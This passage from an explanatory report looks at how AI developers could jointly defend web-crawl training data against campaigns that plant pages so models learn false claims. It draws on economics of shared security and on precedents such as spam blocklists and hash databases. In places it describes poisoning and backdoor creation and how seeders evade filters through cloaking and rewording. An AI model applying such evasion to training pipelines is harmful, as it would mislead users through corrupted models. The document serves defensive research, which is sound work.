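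Canary strings are useful for text that honest people publish but don't want models to learn from. A researcher who posts 500 sample comments from the supplement seller's campaign for others to study could end up spreading the claim if the comments have no canary string. Canary strings do nothing directly against the seller, because seeders will not label their own pages.

The order of filtering matters because C4's rules delete lines that do not end in a punctuation mark, and a canary string usually sits on a line of its own. A developer who applied those rules before searching for the string would delete it, keep the sample comments and then find nothing to exclude. The search would also miss copies that leave the string out.

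Canary strings are also open to abuse. If developers dropped every page that contained one, the seller could post the string in the comments under a hospital's article about migraine, and the article would disappear from their corpora. Developers could prevent this by ignoring strings that appear in comments, but they would need text-extraction software that separates comments from articles.

### Independent filtering intermediaries

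Baack proposes a larger change, in which independent organizations would filter Common Crawl continuously and publicly. The people who made the most popular filtered versions did so to train their own language models. They published the results and moved on, so the filters did not improve in response to criticism. An organization that wasn't building a model could keep improving its filters.

Continuous work would be particularly valuable against seeding because campaigns change. An intermediary could search each monthly crawl for coordinated pages, investigate reports, correct its mistakes and reissue its lists. UT1 shows that one person can keep a popular domain list current for years, but identifying a seeding campaign takes more investigation than identifying a porn site.

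Baack also wants developers to use a greater variety of filtered versions. A single intermediary serving everyone would work against that aim, since all its users would share its mistakes. Several intermediaries with different methods would reduce that risk but cost more.

### How much do several detectors add?

Suppose three developers each have a detector that catches 40 percent of seeding campaigns. If the detectors succeed and fail independently, the chance that all three miss a campaign is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6 percent, so together they catch

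1 − 0.6³ = 78.4 percent

If the three developers all run copies of one detector, they still catch 40 percent, however many copies they add.

False positives add up too. If three detectors each wrongly flag 1 percent of clean pages, independently of one another, then at least one of them flags 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 percent, of clean pages. The table assumes 2 billion clean pages, so about 59 million would be wrongly flagged. It also assumes 1 million planted pages and applies the 40 percent rate to them.

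| Rule for flagging a page | Planted pages caught | Clean pages flagged | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One detector alone | 400,000 | 20 million | 2% |
| Any of three detectors | 784,000 | 59 million | 1% |
| At least two of three | 352,000 | 600,000 | 37% |
| All three | 64,000 | 2,000 | 97% |

If developers flag a page only when two detectors agree, they catch nearly as many planted pages as one detector would alone, with about a thirtieth of the false alarms. Pooling may be as useful for confirming suspicions as for finding new ones. Developers could, for example, delete a page when all three detectors agree and send it to a human reviewer when only two do.

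These figures depend on the detectors being independent, which real ones will only approximate because some campaigns are harder for everyone to detect. Suppose each detector catches 70 percent of clumsy campaigns and 10 percent of careful ones, and that the two kinds are equally common. Each detector still catches 40 percent on average, but the three together catch 97.3 percent of the clumsy campaigns and 27.1 percent of the careful ones, or 62 percent overall instead of 78.

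Developers' detectors will fail more independently if they use different evidence. A text classifier, a link analysis and a snapshot comparison are less likely to all miss the same campaign than three text classifiers trained on the same examples. Several detectors may also flag the same innocent page, such as one that discusses migraine capsules in detail, and requiring two to agree would then remove fewer false alarms than the table suggests.

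### Sharing evidence or sharing verdicts

Developers could share a verdict, such as "this site is seeding", or the evidence behind it. In the supplement seller's case, the evidence might be that forty sites appeared within two weeks, recommended the same capsules, and showed CCBot an article that ordinary visitors never saw.

A verdict is easier to use, because a small research group can delete a listed domain in seconds but may have nobody to study forty websites. But developers may not agree on what counts as seeding. A hospital that follows Common Crawl's advice on visibility also places text on the web partly so that models will learn it. One developer might exclude all state media, while another might keep them because it wants its model to recognize official positions. TildeOpen's developers removed domains under EU sanctions, which is a less obvious test for a developer in Brazil.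 Baack similarly points out that harmful content can mean something quite different in another place or time.

Listing only verdicts also makes mistakes hard to spot, such as the blogging platforms on UT1. If a list gave a reason and a date for each entry, users could more easily find such errors and identify outdated entries, such as a domain that has changed owners.

Sharing evidence also has drawbacks. It takes longer to prepare and read, and if it is public, the seller learns which of his habits gave him away. A workable compromise might be to publish the list with a short reason for each entry, such as "cloaking" or "copies of a known text", and give the details only to developers who need to check an entry. Each developer could then decide which reasons justify removal. Common Crawl could publish such labels without giving up its policy, because the pages would stay in the archive.

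### Labels that arrive late

Suppose a developer downloads the October crawl and finishes training a model in February, and in April an investigator identifies the migraine page as part of a campaign. Labeling the page then can't remove its claim from the finished model. During training, the page and every other document each slightly changed some of the billions of numbers that make up the model, so there is no separate entry to delete. The developer could train the model again without the page, which is expensive, or tune it to answer questions about migraine differently.

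The label is still useful for later models because developers keep using old crawls, but a developer benefits only if it checks those crawls again. A developer that filtered the October crawl once and saved the result will keep training on the page.

Common Crawl is also unlikely to delete the page. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*, Common Crawl's storage logs show no changes to content files since 2016. It has no legal obligation to keep everything, since, as News Media Alliance points out, its terms of use let it remove any content at any time. The obstacles are its file format and its policy. Even if Common Crawl deleted the page, developers would still have the copies they had already downloaded.

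Labels suit a permanent archive because Common Crawl can publish them in separate files and correct them without changing the original captures. A label can identify a capture by its address and date. Everyone who downloaded that crawl has the same capture, so they can all use the same label.

Common Crawl's current method for opt-outs, which includes hiding addresses from its public search tools, would work poorly against seeding. An auditor who searched the index, as the llms.txt researchers did, would no longer find the migraine page, but a developer who processed the full files would still train on it. A new label in the archive also would not change the copies of derived corpora, such as DCLM-Baseline, that developers already have. Those developers would have to match the labels against their documents' source addresses themselves or wait for a corrected release.

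## Why would a developer pay for a defense its rivals can use for free?

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves as much for everyone else and nobody can keep others from using it. A published blocklist of seeded sites is a public good because any number of developers can download it and its maker cannot stop them. A private classifier meets only the first condition, since its owner could copy it for rivals at almost no cost but can refuse to. Some defenses fall between these two, such as fingerprints that a group of developers shares only with its members, and economists call these club goods.

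People often don't pay for something they can use for free, which is called free-riding. If enough developers free-ride on a shared defense, nobody may build it.

### Ten developers and one detection team

Suppose seeding costs each of ten developers $3 million, and a team that publishes its findings would prevent all of it for $10 million (the numbers are made up). Together, the developers would save $30 million by spending $10 million. But a developer that funded the team by itself would spend $10 million to save $3 million, so none does.

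If all ten developers shared the cost, each would spend 1 and save 3. Four would be enough, since each would spend 2.5 and still save 3. But the other six would save 3 and spend nothing, so every developer would rather be one of the six. If they all wait for four others to volunteer, nobody hires the team.

Now suppose that one developer is much larger and would lose 12. It pays the 10 and comes out ahead by 2, and the nine others each avoid a loss of 3 without paying. Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that the largest members of a group tend to pay for what the whole group uses. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* traces research on how allies share the cost of defense to a 1966 article by Olson and Richard Zeckhauser. NATO is a recurring example in that research.

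The large developer will still buy less detection than the group needs. Varian writes each member's expected payoff as

P(F) × v − c × x

where x is the member's effort, c is what a unit of effort costs it, and v is what it gains if the defense works. F combines everyone's efforts into one number, and P is the chance of success at that level. When efforts simply add up, the member with the highest ratio of v to c wants the most effort. Once it has supplied that amount, more is not worth the cost to anyone else, so it does all the work.

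For example, suppose each unit of effort costs 1, and x units reduce the share of campaigns that slip through to e^(−x). A developer with v at stake stops when v × e^(−x) = 1, at which point one campaign in v still gets through. The large developer, with 12 at stake, stops at one in 12, or 8.3 percent. If it counted the losses of all ten developers (12 + 9 × 3 = 39), it would continue until one in 39 got through, or 2.6 percent. The small developers, with 3 at stake each, would have stopped at one in three, so they have no reason to add anything.

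Varian also shows that the member who does the work may not be the one who can do it most cheaply. A university laboratory might be able to find seeded pages for half of what a developer would pay, but it has no reason to start because it has little to lose from seeding.

### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Protection does not always depend on the sum of everyone's efforts. Varian takes three cases from a 1983 article by the economist Jack Hirshleifer and illustrates them with the walls of a city:

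- Total effort: the strength of a single wall depends on all the builders' work added together.
- Weakest link: the wall varies in height, and the enemy climbs over at the lowest point.
- Best shot: the city has several walls, and only the highest one matters.

In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by building higher than the neighbor who builds lowest. The builders may all settle at any common height from zero up to the height the least motivated builder wants. If building costs differ, a larger group is less safe on average because it is more likely to include someone with very high costs. In the best-shot case, one builder does all the work and the others contribute nothing.

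Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, report far less free-riding than traditional theory predicts. Their experiments also confirmed that free-riding is least common in weakest-link situations and most common in best-shot ones.

Pooled defenses against seeding include examples of all three:

| Pooled measure | Closest case | Reason |
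| --- | --- | --- |
| Published list of seeded sites | best shot | once one developer has found a site, finding it again adds little |
| Comment filter in a free extraction program | best shot | one good version serves everyone who uses the program |
| Several detectors that use different evidence | between best shot and total effort | a weaker detector still catches some campaigns that the best one misses |
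| Checking old crawls for seeded pages | total effort | developers can divide the crawls among themselves |
| Keeping shared evidence from seeders | weakest link | one leak is enough |
| Derived corpora that developers combine | weakest link | a planted page has to pass only the most careless corpus's filters |

Cornes (2007), *Weak Links, Good Shots*, studies the in-between cases, which he calls "weaker link" and "better shot". They probably describe real detection better than the pure best-shot case, because no detector catches everything. Still, finding seeded sites is close to the best-shot case, where free-riding is worst.

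### When a careless corpus undermines careful filtering

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) examines what happens when one party's carelessness can harm another that has protected itself. Its main example is two airlines that transfer luggage to each other. Each can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but not the bags it receives from the other.

In their example, screening costs 95. Without it, an airline has a 10 percent chance of accepting a bomb that would cost it 1,000, so its expected loss is 100. If the other airline does not screen, there is also a 20 percent chance that a bomb arrives in a transferred bag, which adds an expected loss of up to 200. The table gives one airline's expected total cost.

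| | Other airline screens | Other airline does not screen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This airline screens | 95 | 295 |
| This airline does not screen | 100 | 280 |

(The last figure is 100 + 0.9 × 200, because a bomb in a transferred bag matters only if the airline's own bags have not already destroyed the plane.)

An airline should therefore screen if the other one does, and not screen if the other one doesn't. Both outcomes are stable, although each airline pays 95 when both screen and 280 when neither does. In general, if p is the chance of a bomb in an airline's own bags, q is the chance of one in a transferred bag and L is the loss, screening is worth up to pL (here 100) when the other airline screens, but only pL(1 − q) (here 80) when it doesn't.

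Developers are in a similar position if they train on both their own filtered crawls and corpora that others have published. Careful filtering keeps the migraine page out of a developer's own crawl, but the page can still enter its training data through someone else's corpus.

A bag can damage only one plane, but any number of developers can copy a corpus. Kunreuther and Heal make the same distinction for computer networks, where one infected machine can infect all the others. With n members, and none of the others protected, protection is then worth only

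pL × (1 − q)^(n − 1)

With the airline numbers, protecting oneself when no other member does is worth 80 in a group of two and about 13 in a group of ten. The value falls toward zero as the group grows.

These calculations assume that a second bomb does no further harm. That is roughly true of a backdoor, since a few hundred documents may be enough to create one and more would change little. It is much less true of the seller's campaign if models favor his capsules more strongly the more often the capsules appear in their training text. In that case, a developer that removes half of his pages benefits somewhat, even if the other half arrives in a borrowed corpus.

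A developer can also protect itself by checking the corpora it borrows. Heal and Kunreuther (2004) note in *Interdependent Security* that El Al inspected transferred bags as well as its own, so other airlines' carelessness could not harm it in this way. A developer doing the same would run its own detector over every borrowed corpus, which removes part of the reason for borrowing one.

Heal and Kunreuther also explain when persuading a few members of a group to invest can change everyone's behavior. In the airline example, a subsidy of slightly more than 15 would persuade one airline to screen whatever the other did. The other airline could then save 100 by spending 95, so it would screen without a subsidy. In larger groups, they look for the smallest set of members whose investment would lead all the rest to invest.

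Tipping does not happen when the investment produces knowledge that others can use, as with research and development, because the more some members invest, the less reason the others have to invest. Filtering borrowed corpora resembles the airline case, while finding seeded sites resembles research. A funder who persuaded the publishers of a few popular corpora to filter carefully might therefore lead other publishers to do the same, but paying one developer to publish a list of seeded sites would give other developers a reason to stop looking for them.

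### Do defended developers push seeders toward weaker ones?

A homeowner who puts up a sign announcing a burglar alarm shifts some of his risk to his neighbors. If a thief picks one of n houses at random, each has a 1/n chance of being burgled. Kunreuther and Heal point out that once the thief rules out one house, the risk to each of the others rises to 1/(n − 1).

Hidden precautions have the opposite effect. LoJack is a concealed device that helps police find stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have it, so each one installed makes stealing any car riskier. Kunreuther and Heal cite research by Ayres and Levitt, which found that in high-crime areas the benefit to society of one more LoJack was up to 15 times its cost. The car's owner got less than a tenth of that benefit.

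One page in Common Crawl can reach all ten developers, so the supplement seller usually doesn't have to choose among them. If two of them learn to remove the page, he reaches two fewer developers but frees up no effort to spend on the other eight. Displacement becomes more likely when he tailors his work to one developer, for example by rewording a page until it passes a particular classifier or by showing it only to certain crawlers.

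Varian's model of an attacker suggests that the seller would then target developers with less at stake. In the model, the attacker gives up if the defender's ratio of effort cost to stake is lower than his own. Otherwise he continues, and the defender has to spend as much as it can. If a unit of effort costs everyone 1 and the seller stands to gain 5, his ratio is 1/5. He gives up on the developer with 12 at stake (1/12), but not on those with 3 at stake (1/3). Small developers are also more likely to use public filters, which he can test his pages against.

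No one knows how often seeders switch targets in this way. The HalfLife study, for example, could not have detected a switch because it followed planted comments through only one developer's pipeline.

Pooling would reduce displacement by giving small developers the same protection as large ones. Secrecy would also help, because a seller who can't tell which developers use the shared detector can't work around them. A public blocklist would be less effective at this, since it tells the seller which of his sites to abandon. But a secret list protects only the developers who have access to it.

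### Is clean data worth more as a secret?

In the calculation with ten developers, the large one publishes its findings, but it could keep them secret instead. If a more reliable chatbot would win it $4 million of business while its rivals' chatbots still recommend useless capsules, publishing would cost it that $4 million and save the nine others $27 million. The group would gain $23 million, but the large developer would have no reason to publish.

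The others could in principle buy the list, since any price between 4 and 27 would leave both sides better off. But they can't judge the list before seeing it, and once they've seen it they no longer need to buy it. A subscription to future updates would avoid part of this problem.

Baack reports that leading companies keep quiet about their training data for "competitive reasons". Secrecy probably gives them less of an advantage in defending against seeding than in improving data quality generally. A better quality classifier can raise a model's benchmark scores, which customers compare, but few customers would notice that one chatbot recommends dubious capsules slightly less often than another. A developer could therefore keep its quality classifier private and still share a list of seeded domains, which reveals little about the rest of its corpus. It may still hesitate, because reporting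 a campaign can mean admitting that its own model learned from it.

### What Common Crawl's users have paid

Companies can use Common Crawl's archive without paying for it, which makes it a real test of free-riding. Grantable's *Commoncrawl Foundation*, a list of grants compiled from tax filings, shows one grant for 2020, the year OpenAI published GPT-3. It was $75,000 from Gil Elbaz's family foundation.

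Commoncrawl Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for 2021 reports $330,000 in contributions, the same amount Grantable lists from Elbaz's foundation that year. Common Crawl spent $150,906. It had no employee who earned more than $50,000, but it paid $94,548 to a software contractor, who may be the single employee Baack describes. Intellispect's *Commoncrawl Foundation* puts total expenses for 2022 at $170,100.

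AI developers then began to contribute. According to PPC Land, OpenAI and Anthropic gave $250,000 each in 2023. Together, they matched the $500,000 that Elbaz's foundation gave that year and gave almost three times what Common Crawl had spent in 2022. Grantable also lists $25,000 from the Allen Institute for AI in 2023 and $100,000 from Stanford University in 2024.

Common Crawl's costs rose as well. A second Grantable page lists its 2024 revenue as about $1.5 million and the combined pay of its executive director and chief technology officer as $352,494. Their pay alone was more than twice the whole organization's expenses two years earlier. The grants Grantable lists account for only $610,000 of the 2024 revenue. The list excludes company gifts, which may make up part of the rest.

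PPC Land reports that the director has put the cost of running Common Crawl at "millions of dollars" and that the organization calls the two companies' gifts a small fraction of its operating needs. Those statements are hard to reconcile with revenue of $1.5 million. Part of the reason may be that some of the support is not in cash. *Common Crawl Foundation*, a profile by the web archive consortium IIPC, says the archive is part of Amazon's program for sponsoring open data.

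For most of Common Crawl's history, one donor who cared unusually about the archive paid for nearly all of it and everyone else used it, much as Olson's argument implies. But that donor, Elbaz, wanted to spread access to web data rather than protect a model of his own. The 2023 gifts are evidence against the most pessimistic version of the theory, in which companies with free access would have given nothing. But the gifts were small for companies that depend on web text, and they supported the archive in general rather than work against seeding.

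In April 2026, the Apache Software Foundation (2026) announced a $1.5 million donation from Anthropic, six times the company's earlier reported gift to Common Crawl. The foundation maintains free software that many AI systems use. Anthropic's chief information security officer called the donation "a direct investment in the resilience and integrity of the systems" that AI depends on. Anthropic's rivals use the same software and benefit equally, so the donation shows that a developer will sometimes pay for shared security when its own systems are clearly exposed.

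### Why developers give away corpora and filters

Hugging Face, the Allen Institute, IBM and Nvidia publish filtered corpora or filtering tools that any rival can use. They needed most of that work for their own models or research anyway, which helps explain why they publish it even though nobody would in the simplest model of free-riding. Once a developer has spent 10 on a filter because it expects to gain 12 from it, publishing the filter costs very little more, so even a modest benefit from publishing can justify doing so.

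The benefits differ, and some are inferences. The Allen Institute is a nonprofit whose purpose includes open research. Nvidia sells chips that developers train models on, so it probably gains when good data makes training easier for more customers. Hugging Face runs a site where developers share models and datasets, and popular datasets bring people to it.

When Common Crawl labeled its crawls with IBM's GneissWeb tools, IBM benefited from having another organization apply and test its methods on far more pages. The software is now a project of the Linux Foundation's AI and data group, and IBM can use any improvements others make to it.

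All of these motives are weaker for a company that mainly sells access to its models, because a better public corpus helps its direct competitors. They are also weaker for detecting seeding than for general filtering. A developer can publish a corpus once, but someone has to keep updating a list of seeded sites, and that ongoing work is no longer a by-product of training one model.

### Fees, matched funding, public money and procurement

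Membership fees can work if members get something that others do not. TechRadar's *Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon are paying up for ‘enterprise’ access to Wikipedia* describes how the Wikimedia Foundation charges companies, including Google, Mistral AI and Perplexity, for fast, high-volume access to articles that anyone can read for free. A detection group could give members new findings immediately and publish them months later. Early access would be worth paying for because seeding campaigns change.

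The delay would leave nonmembers exposed, and some of them publish corpora that members reuse. The group could admit small developers for free and lose little in fees. It could also set conditions for membership. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could require its members to screen all bags and to refuse transfers from airlines that do not. Members of a detection group might similarly agree not to train on unchecked corpora, if competition law allowed it.

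Matched funding or conditional pledges address the fear of paying while others do not. Each of the ten developers could promise $1 million on condition that all the others did too. A developer that refused would then keep its $1 million but lose the $3 million the project would have saved it. This works only if the developers believe that the project would really stop, since four of them could profitably continue without the rest. Collecting the pledges at the same time also helps. Varian finds that total effort is never higher, and can be lower, when members decide one after another, because an early mover can commit to paying nothing and leave the cost to someone else.

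A large first gift can also attract others. FOSS Force's *Apache Spins Anthropic’s $1.5M Into ‘Responsible AI’ Initiative* (2026) reports that the Apache foundation hopes to raise $10 million for a program lasting at least three years, using Anthropic's donation and $250,000 from Alpha-Omega, an open source funding initiative, as seed money. The two gifts cover 17.5 percent of the goal, so most of the money has to come from companies that could use the software without contributing.

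Public money avoids the problem of voluntary payment, and the amount needed would be small compared with AI spending. *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a nonprofit with backing from France, DeepMind and Salesforce. Its $400 million in commitments is more than 250 times Common Crawl's 2024 revenue. But governments are also among the suspected seeders. A state that paid for a blocklist might want its rivals' media on the list and its own left off, so a detection group would need several funders and would have to publish its reasons for each entry.

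Making developers liable for the harm they pass on is harder. *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* (2013) lists liability, insurance, subsidies and fines among the standard ways to encourage investment in security. Varian shows that in weakest-link cases a court has to set a standard of care and charge only those who fell below it, because making whoever caused a failure pay for it isn't enough. Kunreuther and Heal add that it may be impossible to tell whose bag destroyed a plane. With seeding, a court would have to work out which of several corpora led a chatbot to recommend the capsules.

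Governments are large customers, so they could require suppliers to check their training data against a shared blocklist. This would increase the list's use but would not fund it, because suppliers could download it for free. If governments also required suppliers to help fund the list, or to report the seeded sites they find, suppliers would have a reason to contribute. Suppose a government contract brought each developer a profit of 2. A developer that refused to pay its share of 1 would lose the contract, and so lose more than it saved. But governments cannot inspect most commercial training data, so they would have to ask for something they can check, such as proof of payment. A supplier could provide that and still filter its own data carelessly.

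## Have rivals shared defenses before, and what stood in their way?

Rival companies have shared defenses for decades. Competing mail providers consult the same lists of spammers, and competing social networks check uploads against the same databases of abuse images. Rivals in other fields have refused to share, most clearly the companies that remove fake bank websites. Researchers have measured how much sharing helps and what hinders it in several of these cases.

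### Email blocklists

Spamhaus, a nonprofit, publishes lists of the internet addresses that spam comes from. When a message arrives, the receiving mail server looks up the sender's address and can refuse the connection. The lookup is the same kind of query a browser makes to find a website, so it takes almost no computing power and works with nearly all mail software. According to Spamhaus's *Frequently asked questions*, staff maintain the main list around the clock and rebuild it every five minutes.

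Only a sender's internet provider can ask Spamhaus to take the sender off its blocklist, and the provider must end the abuse and explain how it did so. Spamhaus alone decides whether to grant the request, and it never charges for removal. Mail servers with normal traffic use the list for free, while large networks pay. Those payments help support the list, which limits free-riding.

Spamhaus avoids most arguments about what a message says because it defines spam as bulk email that the recipients did not ask for. In its words, "it's not about content, it's about consent", so even a truthful newsletter is spam if it is sent to a million strangers. There is no such rule for seeding, because the supplement seller needs nobody's consent to publish an article about migraine on his own site, where the crawler collects it.

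Blocklist operators find spammers partly through spamtraps, which are email addresses that no real person uses. Spammers collect these addresses when they scrape the web, and operators list any source that emails enough of them. Developers could do the same for comments by running decoy blogs with open comment forms and treating any comment posted there as suspect. If the seller's software posted about his capsules on ten decoys, developers would know which product name to search for in their own data. The decoys would not reveal his website unless the comments linked to it.

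In *Shades of Grey* (2008), Sinha, Bailey and Jahanian tested how well four of the lists worked on more than a million messages that reached a university network over ten days. They used SpamAssassin, a program that scores each message on many features, to decide which messages were spam. In mailboxes that people had sorted by hand, SpamAssassin missed about 5 percent of the spam and wrongly flagged about half a percent of the legitimate mail.

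| Blocklist | Spam it missed | Legitimate mail it flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SpamCop | 34.9% | 2.3% |
| Spamhaus | 36.3% | 0.6% |
| SORBS | 64.8% | 9.5% |
| NJABL | 98.4% | 0.2% |

SpamCop, Spamhaus and SORBS together still missed 21 percent. If their failures had been independent, they would have missed only 8 percent (0.349 × 0.363 × 0.648). Sinha and colleagues suspect that the operators' spamtraps overlap too much. Of the 67,442 senders that escaped all the lists, only 100 sent 20 or more messages, and most were active on the network for a single second. Low volume would also make it hard to catch a seeder who leaves one comment on each of a thousand sites.

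The lists seldom flagged the same legitimate mail. Requiring at least two of the three to agree would therefore have removed most of the false alarms and still caught 64 percent of the spam, almost as much as SpamCop caught alone. A single list could make serious errors. Six of Google's mail servers were on blocklists even though they sent a great deal of legitimate mail.

Operators also face lawsuits. An email marketing company called e360 sued Spamhaus for defamation and for interfering with its business. According to Justia's *e360 Insight, Inc. v. Spamhaus Project* (2011), the trial court awarded e360 $11.7 million by default. An appeals court threw out that sum, the trial court then set damages at $27,002, and the appeals court cut them to $3. The case took years, and a university group that published a list of seeders might not survive one like it.

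### Phishing sites and the firms that remove them

A phishing site imitates a bank's login page to steal passwords. Banks hire takedown companies to find these sites and get them removed, but in 2008 the companies did not share their findings with one another. If company B knew about a fake page for a bank that had hired company A, B did nothing, and A could not act unless it found the page itself.

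In *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing*, Moore and Clayton (2008) studied six months of phishing reports from several sources, including two takedown companies. They had both companies' lists, so they could see what each was missing. Moore told Harvard Magazine that more than a third of the pages imitating banks were unknown to the company hired to remove them.

Phishing pages stayed online much longer when companies did not know about them. In *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a post on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, Clayton puts the difference at about five days if the company never learned of the site and two days if it learned late. His earlier slides, *Co-operating to tackle "phishing"* (2008), include figures for one company whose brand phishers copied. Fake pages on free web hosts lasted an average of 4.3 hours when the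 company knew about them and 114.7 hours when it did not. It is unclear why anyone removed the pages the company did not know about, but Clayton guesses that people complained directly to the hosts.

The researchers estimated that the lack of sharing put an extra $326 million a year at risk, using what Clayton calls a "rough and ready" model. The slides, which he presented shortly before the paper, show how unevenly the two companies' clients would have benefited:

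| Money at risk over six months | Company A's banks | Company B's banks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual | $276 million | $32 million |
| Expected with sharing | $113 million | $28.5 million |
| Reduction from sharing | $163 million | $3.5 million |

Sharing would have helped Company A's clients far more than Company B's, so B had little reason to agree to a simple swap. B was not necessarily better at detection, since A's banks were larger and Clayton notes that companies missed a bigger proportion of sites for larger banks. A large AI developer with a good detection team would likewise have little reason to swap with a small one.

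Eric Olson of the takedown company Cyveillance argued that forced sharing would make strong companies give expensive data to weak competitors, and that the strong companies would then leave the business. Moore replied in Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?* that earlier security research did not support such a drastic prediction, but he accepted that contributors needed a reward. He proposed a members' club in which a trusted third party combines everyone's reports and members who receive more than they give pay a finder's fee.

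In his example, criminals set up 500 fake pages for company A's bank and 500 for company B's. B finds 100 fake pages for A's bank that A missed, and A finds 200 for B's bank that B missed. B has received 100 more useful reports than it gave, so it pays A for those 100.

Members could cheat by taking a site from the shared list and claiming to have found it themselves. Moore's remedy was to put a few invented addresses in the list, so that anyone who claimed to have found one would reveal the cheating. Readers of the post pointed out that a member could also submit every link it saw in the hope that some were phishing, or even create fake pages to report. An employee of PhishLabs, another takedown company, added that many contracts forbade sharing because the reports came from internet providers who did not want their data passed on.

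*The Phish-Market Protocol* (2010) proposed a cryptographic way for competitors to trade reports of phishing sites without revealing their whole lists. A similar protocol might suit AI developers, who would rather not reveal which pages are in their training data.

Antivirus companies had been sharing samples of suspicious code since the early 1990s. One likely reason for the difference is that a virus threatens every company's customers at once, whereas a phishing page threatens one bank, which has hired one company. Seeded text is more like a virus, because a page in Common Crawl can reach any developer who uses the archive. That gives developers a better reason to share than the takedown companies had, but their customers can put less pressure on them. Clayton expected banks to force the takedown companies to cooperate, since banks paid the bills and could see the losses. A person who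 buys useless capsules on a chatbot's advice has no such power over the developer, and may never learn where the advice came from.

### Threat exchanges

Companies can also share raw reports of attacks through a common platform, called a threat exchange. Facebook, Microsoft and IBM each started one between 2012 and 2015. To estimate what such an exchange could achieve, Thomas, Amira and colleagues built one for *The Abuse Sharing Economy* (2016) from the reports of six Google services, including Gmail, YouTube and the CAPTCHA tests meant to keep out automated users. It covered 45 million internet addresses over two weeks in April 2015.

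Using reports from the other five Google services, an average service could block 14 percent of the abuse aimed at it. The figure was low because attackers specialized, with only 6 percent of the addresses attacking more than one service on the same day. Rivalry can't explain it, since Google owned all six services. The best result was for fake accounts, 43 percent of which came from addresses that had also failed CAPTCHA tests. But honest people fail those tests too, and when the researchers counted only addresses that failed more than 90 percent of the time, the figure fell to 10 percent.

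Blocking listed addresses would also have harmed innocent people, because 62 percent of the addresses carried legitimate traffic. Google would have turned away up to 16 percent of legitimate new accounts, depending on whose list it used. The lists also went out of date quickly. Two thirds of the addresses were abusive for only one day in the two weeks, often because the internet provider then gave them to other customers.

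AI developers should do better than 14 percent because those who train on the same archive face the same planted pages, while Gmail and YouTube face different kinds of abuse. Their lists would also age more slowly if the entries referred to dated captures, since a capture in Common Crawl never changes. But bystanders would be harmed just as much, because listing a forum where the seller has posted three comments affects everyone who posts there, as listing a shared address affects everyone who uses it.

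Competing companies' lists of security threats overlap very little. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 lists of suspicious addresses from public sources, a paid service and Facebook's exchange. In four of the six threat categories it studied, including spam and malware, more than 97 percent of the addresses appeared on only one list. Paid lists also overlap little. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading commercial vendors' data on 22 groups of attackers that both claimed to track. The data overlapped by only 2.5 to 4 percent on average, and when both vendors listed the same item, one typically listed it a month after the other.

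Low overlap could mean that each company sees a different part of the problem, which would make pooling very useful, or that the lists are full of errors. Both are probably partly true. Li and colleagues found that 33 of the 47 lists contained addresses that were unreachable when they first appeared, and 21 included addresses belonging to very popular websites. They could not fully measure accuracy because nobody has a complete record of which addresses are malicious.

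If entries are mostly correct, the overlap between two lists gives an estimate of what both have missed:

total ≈ (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both

Two developers who compared their lists of seeding campaigns could roughly estimate how many they had both missed, which neither could do alone. Suppose one has identified 40 campaigns and the other 30, with 12 in common. The estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100. Together they know of 58, so about 42 remain undiscovered. The formula assumes that the developers search independently. If both notice only the clumsy campaigns, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

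Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid lists. The professionals cared most about saving their analysts' time, and poor coverage bothered them less than the researchers had expected. Small AI developers may have similar priorities, since they have few people to check a long list.

### Hash databases for abuse and terrorist material

Technology companies have had the most success sharing defenses against images of child sexual abuse. In 2009, Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which turns a picture into a short series of numbers. The program shrinks the picture, removes the color, divides it into a grid and records how brightness varies in each cell. Resizing or recompressing the picture changes the numbers only slightly, so a service can compare an upload's numbers with those of known images and treat a small difference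 as a match. Companies share the numbers without exchanging the images.

This works largely because the companies have little to argue about, since the images are illegal almost everywhere and no caption or context makes them acceptable to publish. Clearinghouses such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States hold lists that companies trust. US law also requires online services to report such material once they know of it, though it does not require them to search for it.

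Sharing defenses against terrorist material has been harder. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared hash database in 2016 and founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. The database held about 300,000 hashes by mid-2020. To avoid disputes about who is a terrorist, the companies at first relied on the United Nations Security Council's sanctions list. That rule did not cover the man who livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, because he belonged to no listed group. GIFCT then added an emergency procedure for such attacks and later widened its criteria.

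Human rights groups objected that outsiders could not inspect GIFCT's hash database, and that automatic removal could destroy evidence of war crimes. A beheading video may be propaganda on one page and part of a news report on another, but its hash is the same on both. GIFCT replies that members don't have to delete content that matches, and that each company applies its own rules.

People recut the Christchurch video, cropped it and filmed it off their screens, and Facebook shared hashes for more than 800 visually distinct versions. Text is even easier to alter, and a reworded migraine article would not match any stored hash.

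A developer could compare meaning instead, using a model that gives similar numbers to passages that say similar things. That would find many reworded copies, but it would also match a pharmacist's page that discusses the capsules and warns against them. PhotoDNA's task is much easier because resizing an abuse image doesn't change what it shows.

| What companies shared | Definition | Cost of checking an item | Operator | Legal duty |
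| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spam sources | bulk mail without consent | one lookup | Spamhaus and others | none to use a list |
| Phishing sites | a fake login page | a person can usually tell by looking | none between the two companies in 2008 | none to share |
| Attack reports | differs by company | one lookup, but entries age quickly | hosts of the exchanges | none in general |
| Child abuse images | illegal almost everywhere | one hash comparison | national clearinghouses | reporting, in the US |
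| Terrorist material | sanctions list plus GIFCT's criteria | one hash comparison, then a judgment about context | GIFCT | removal on official order, in the EU |
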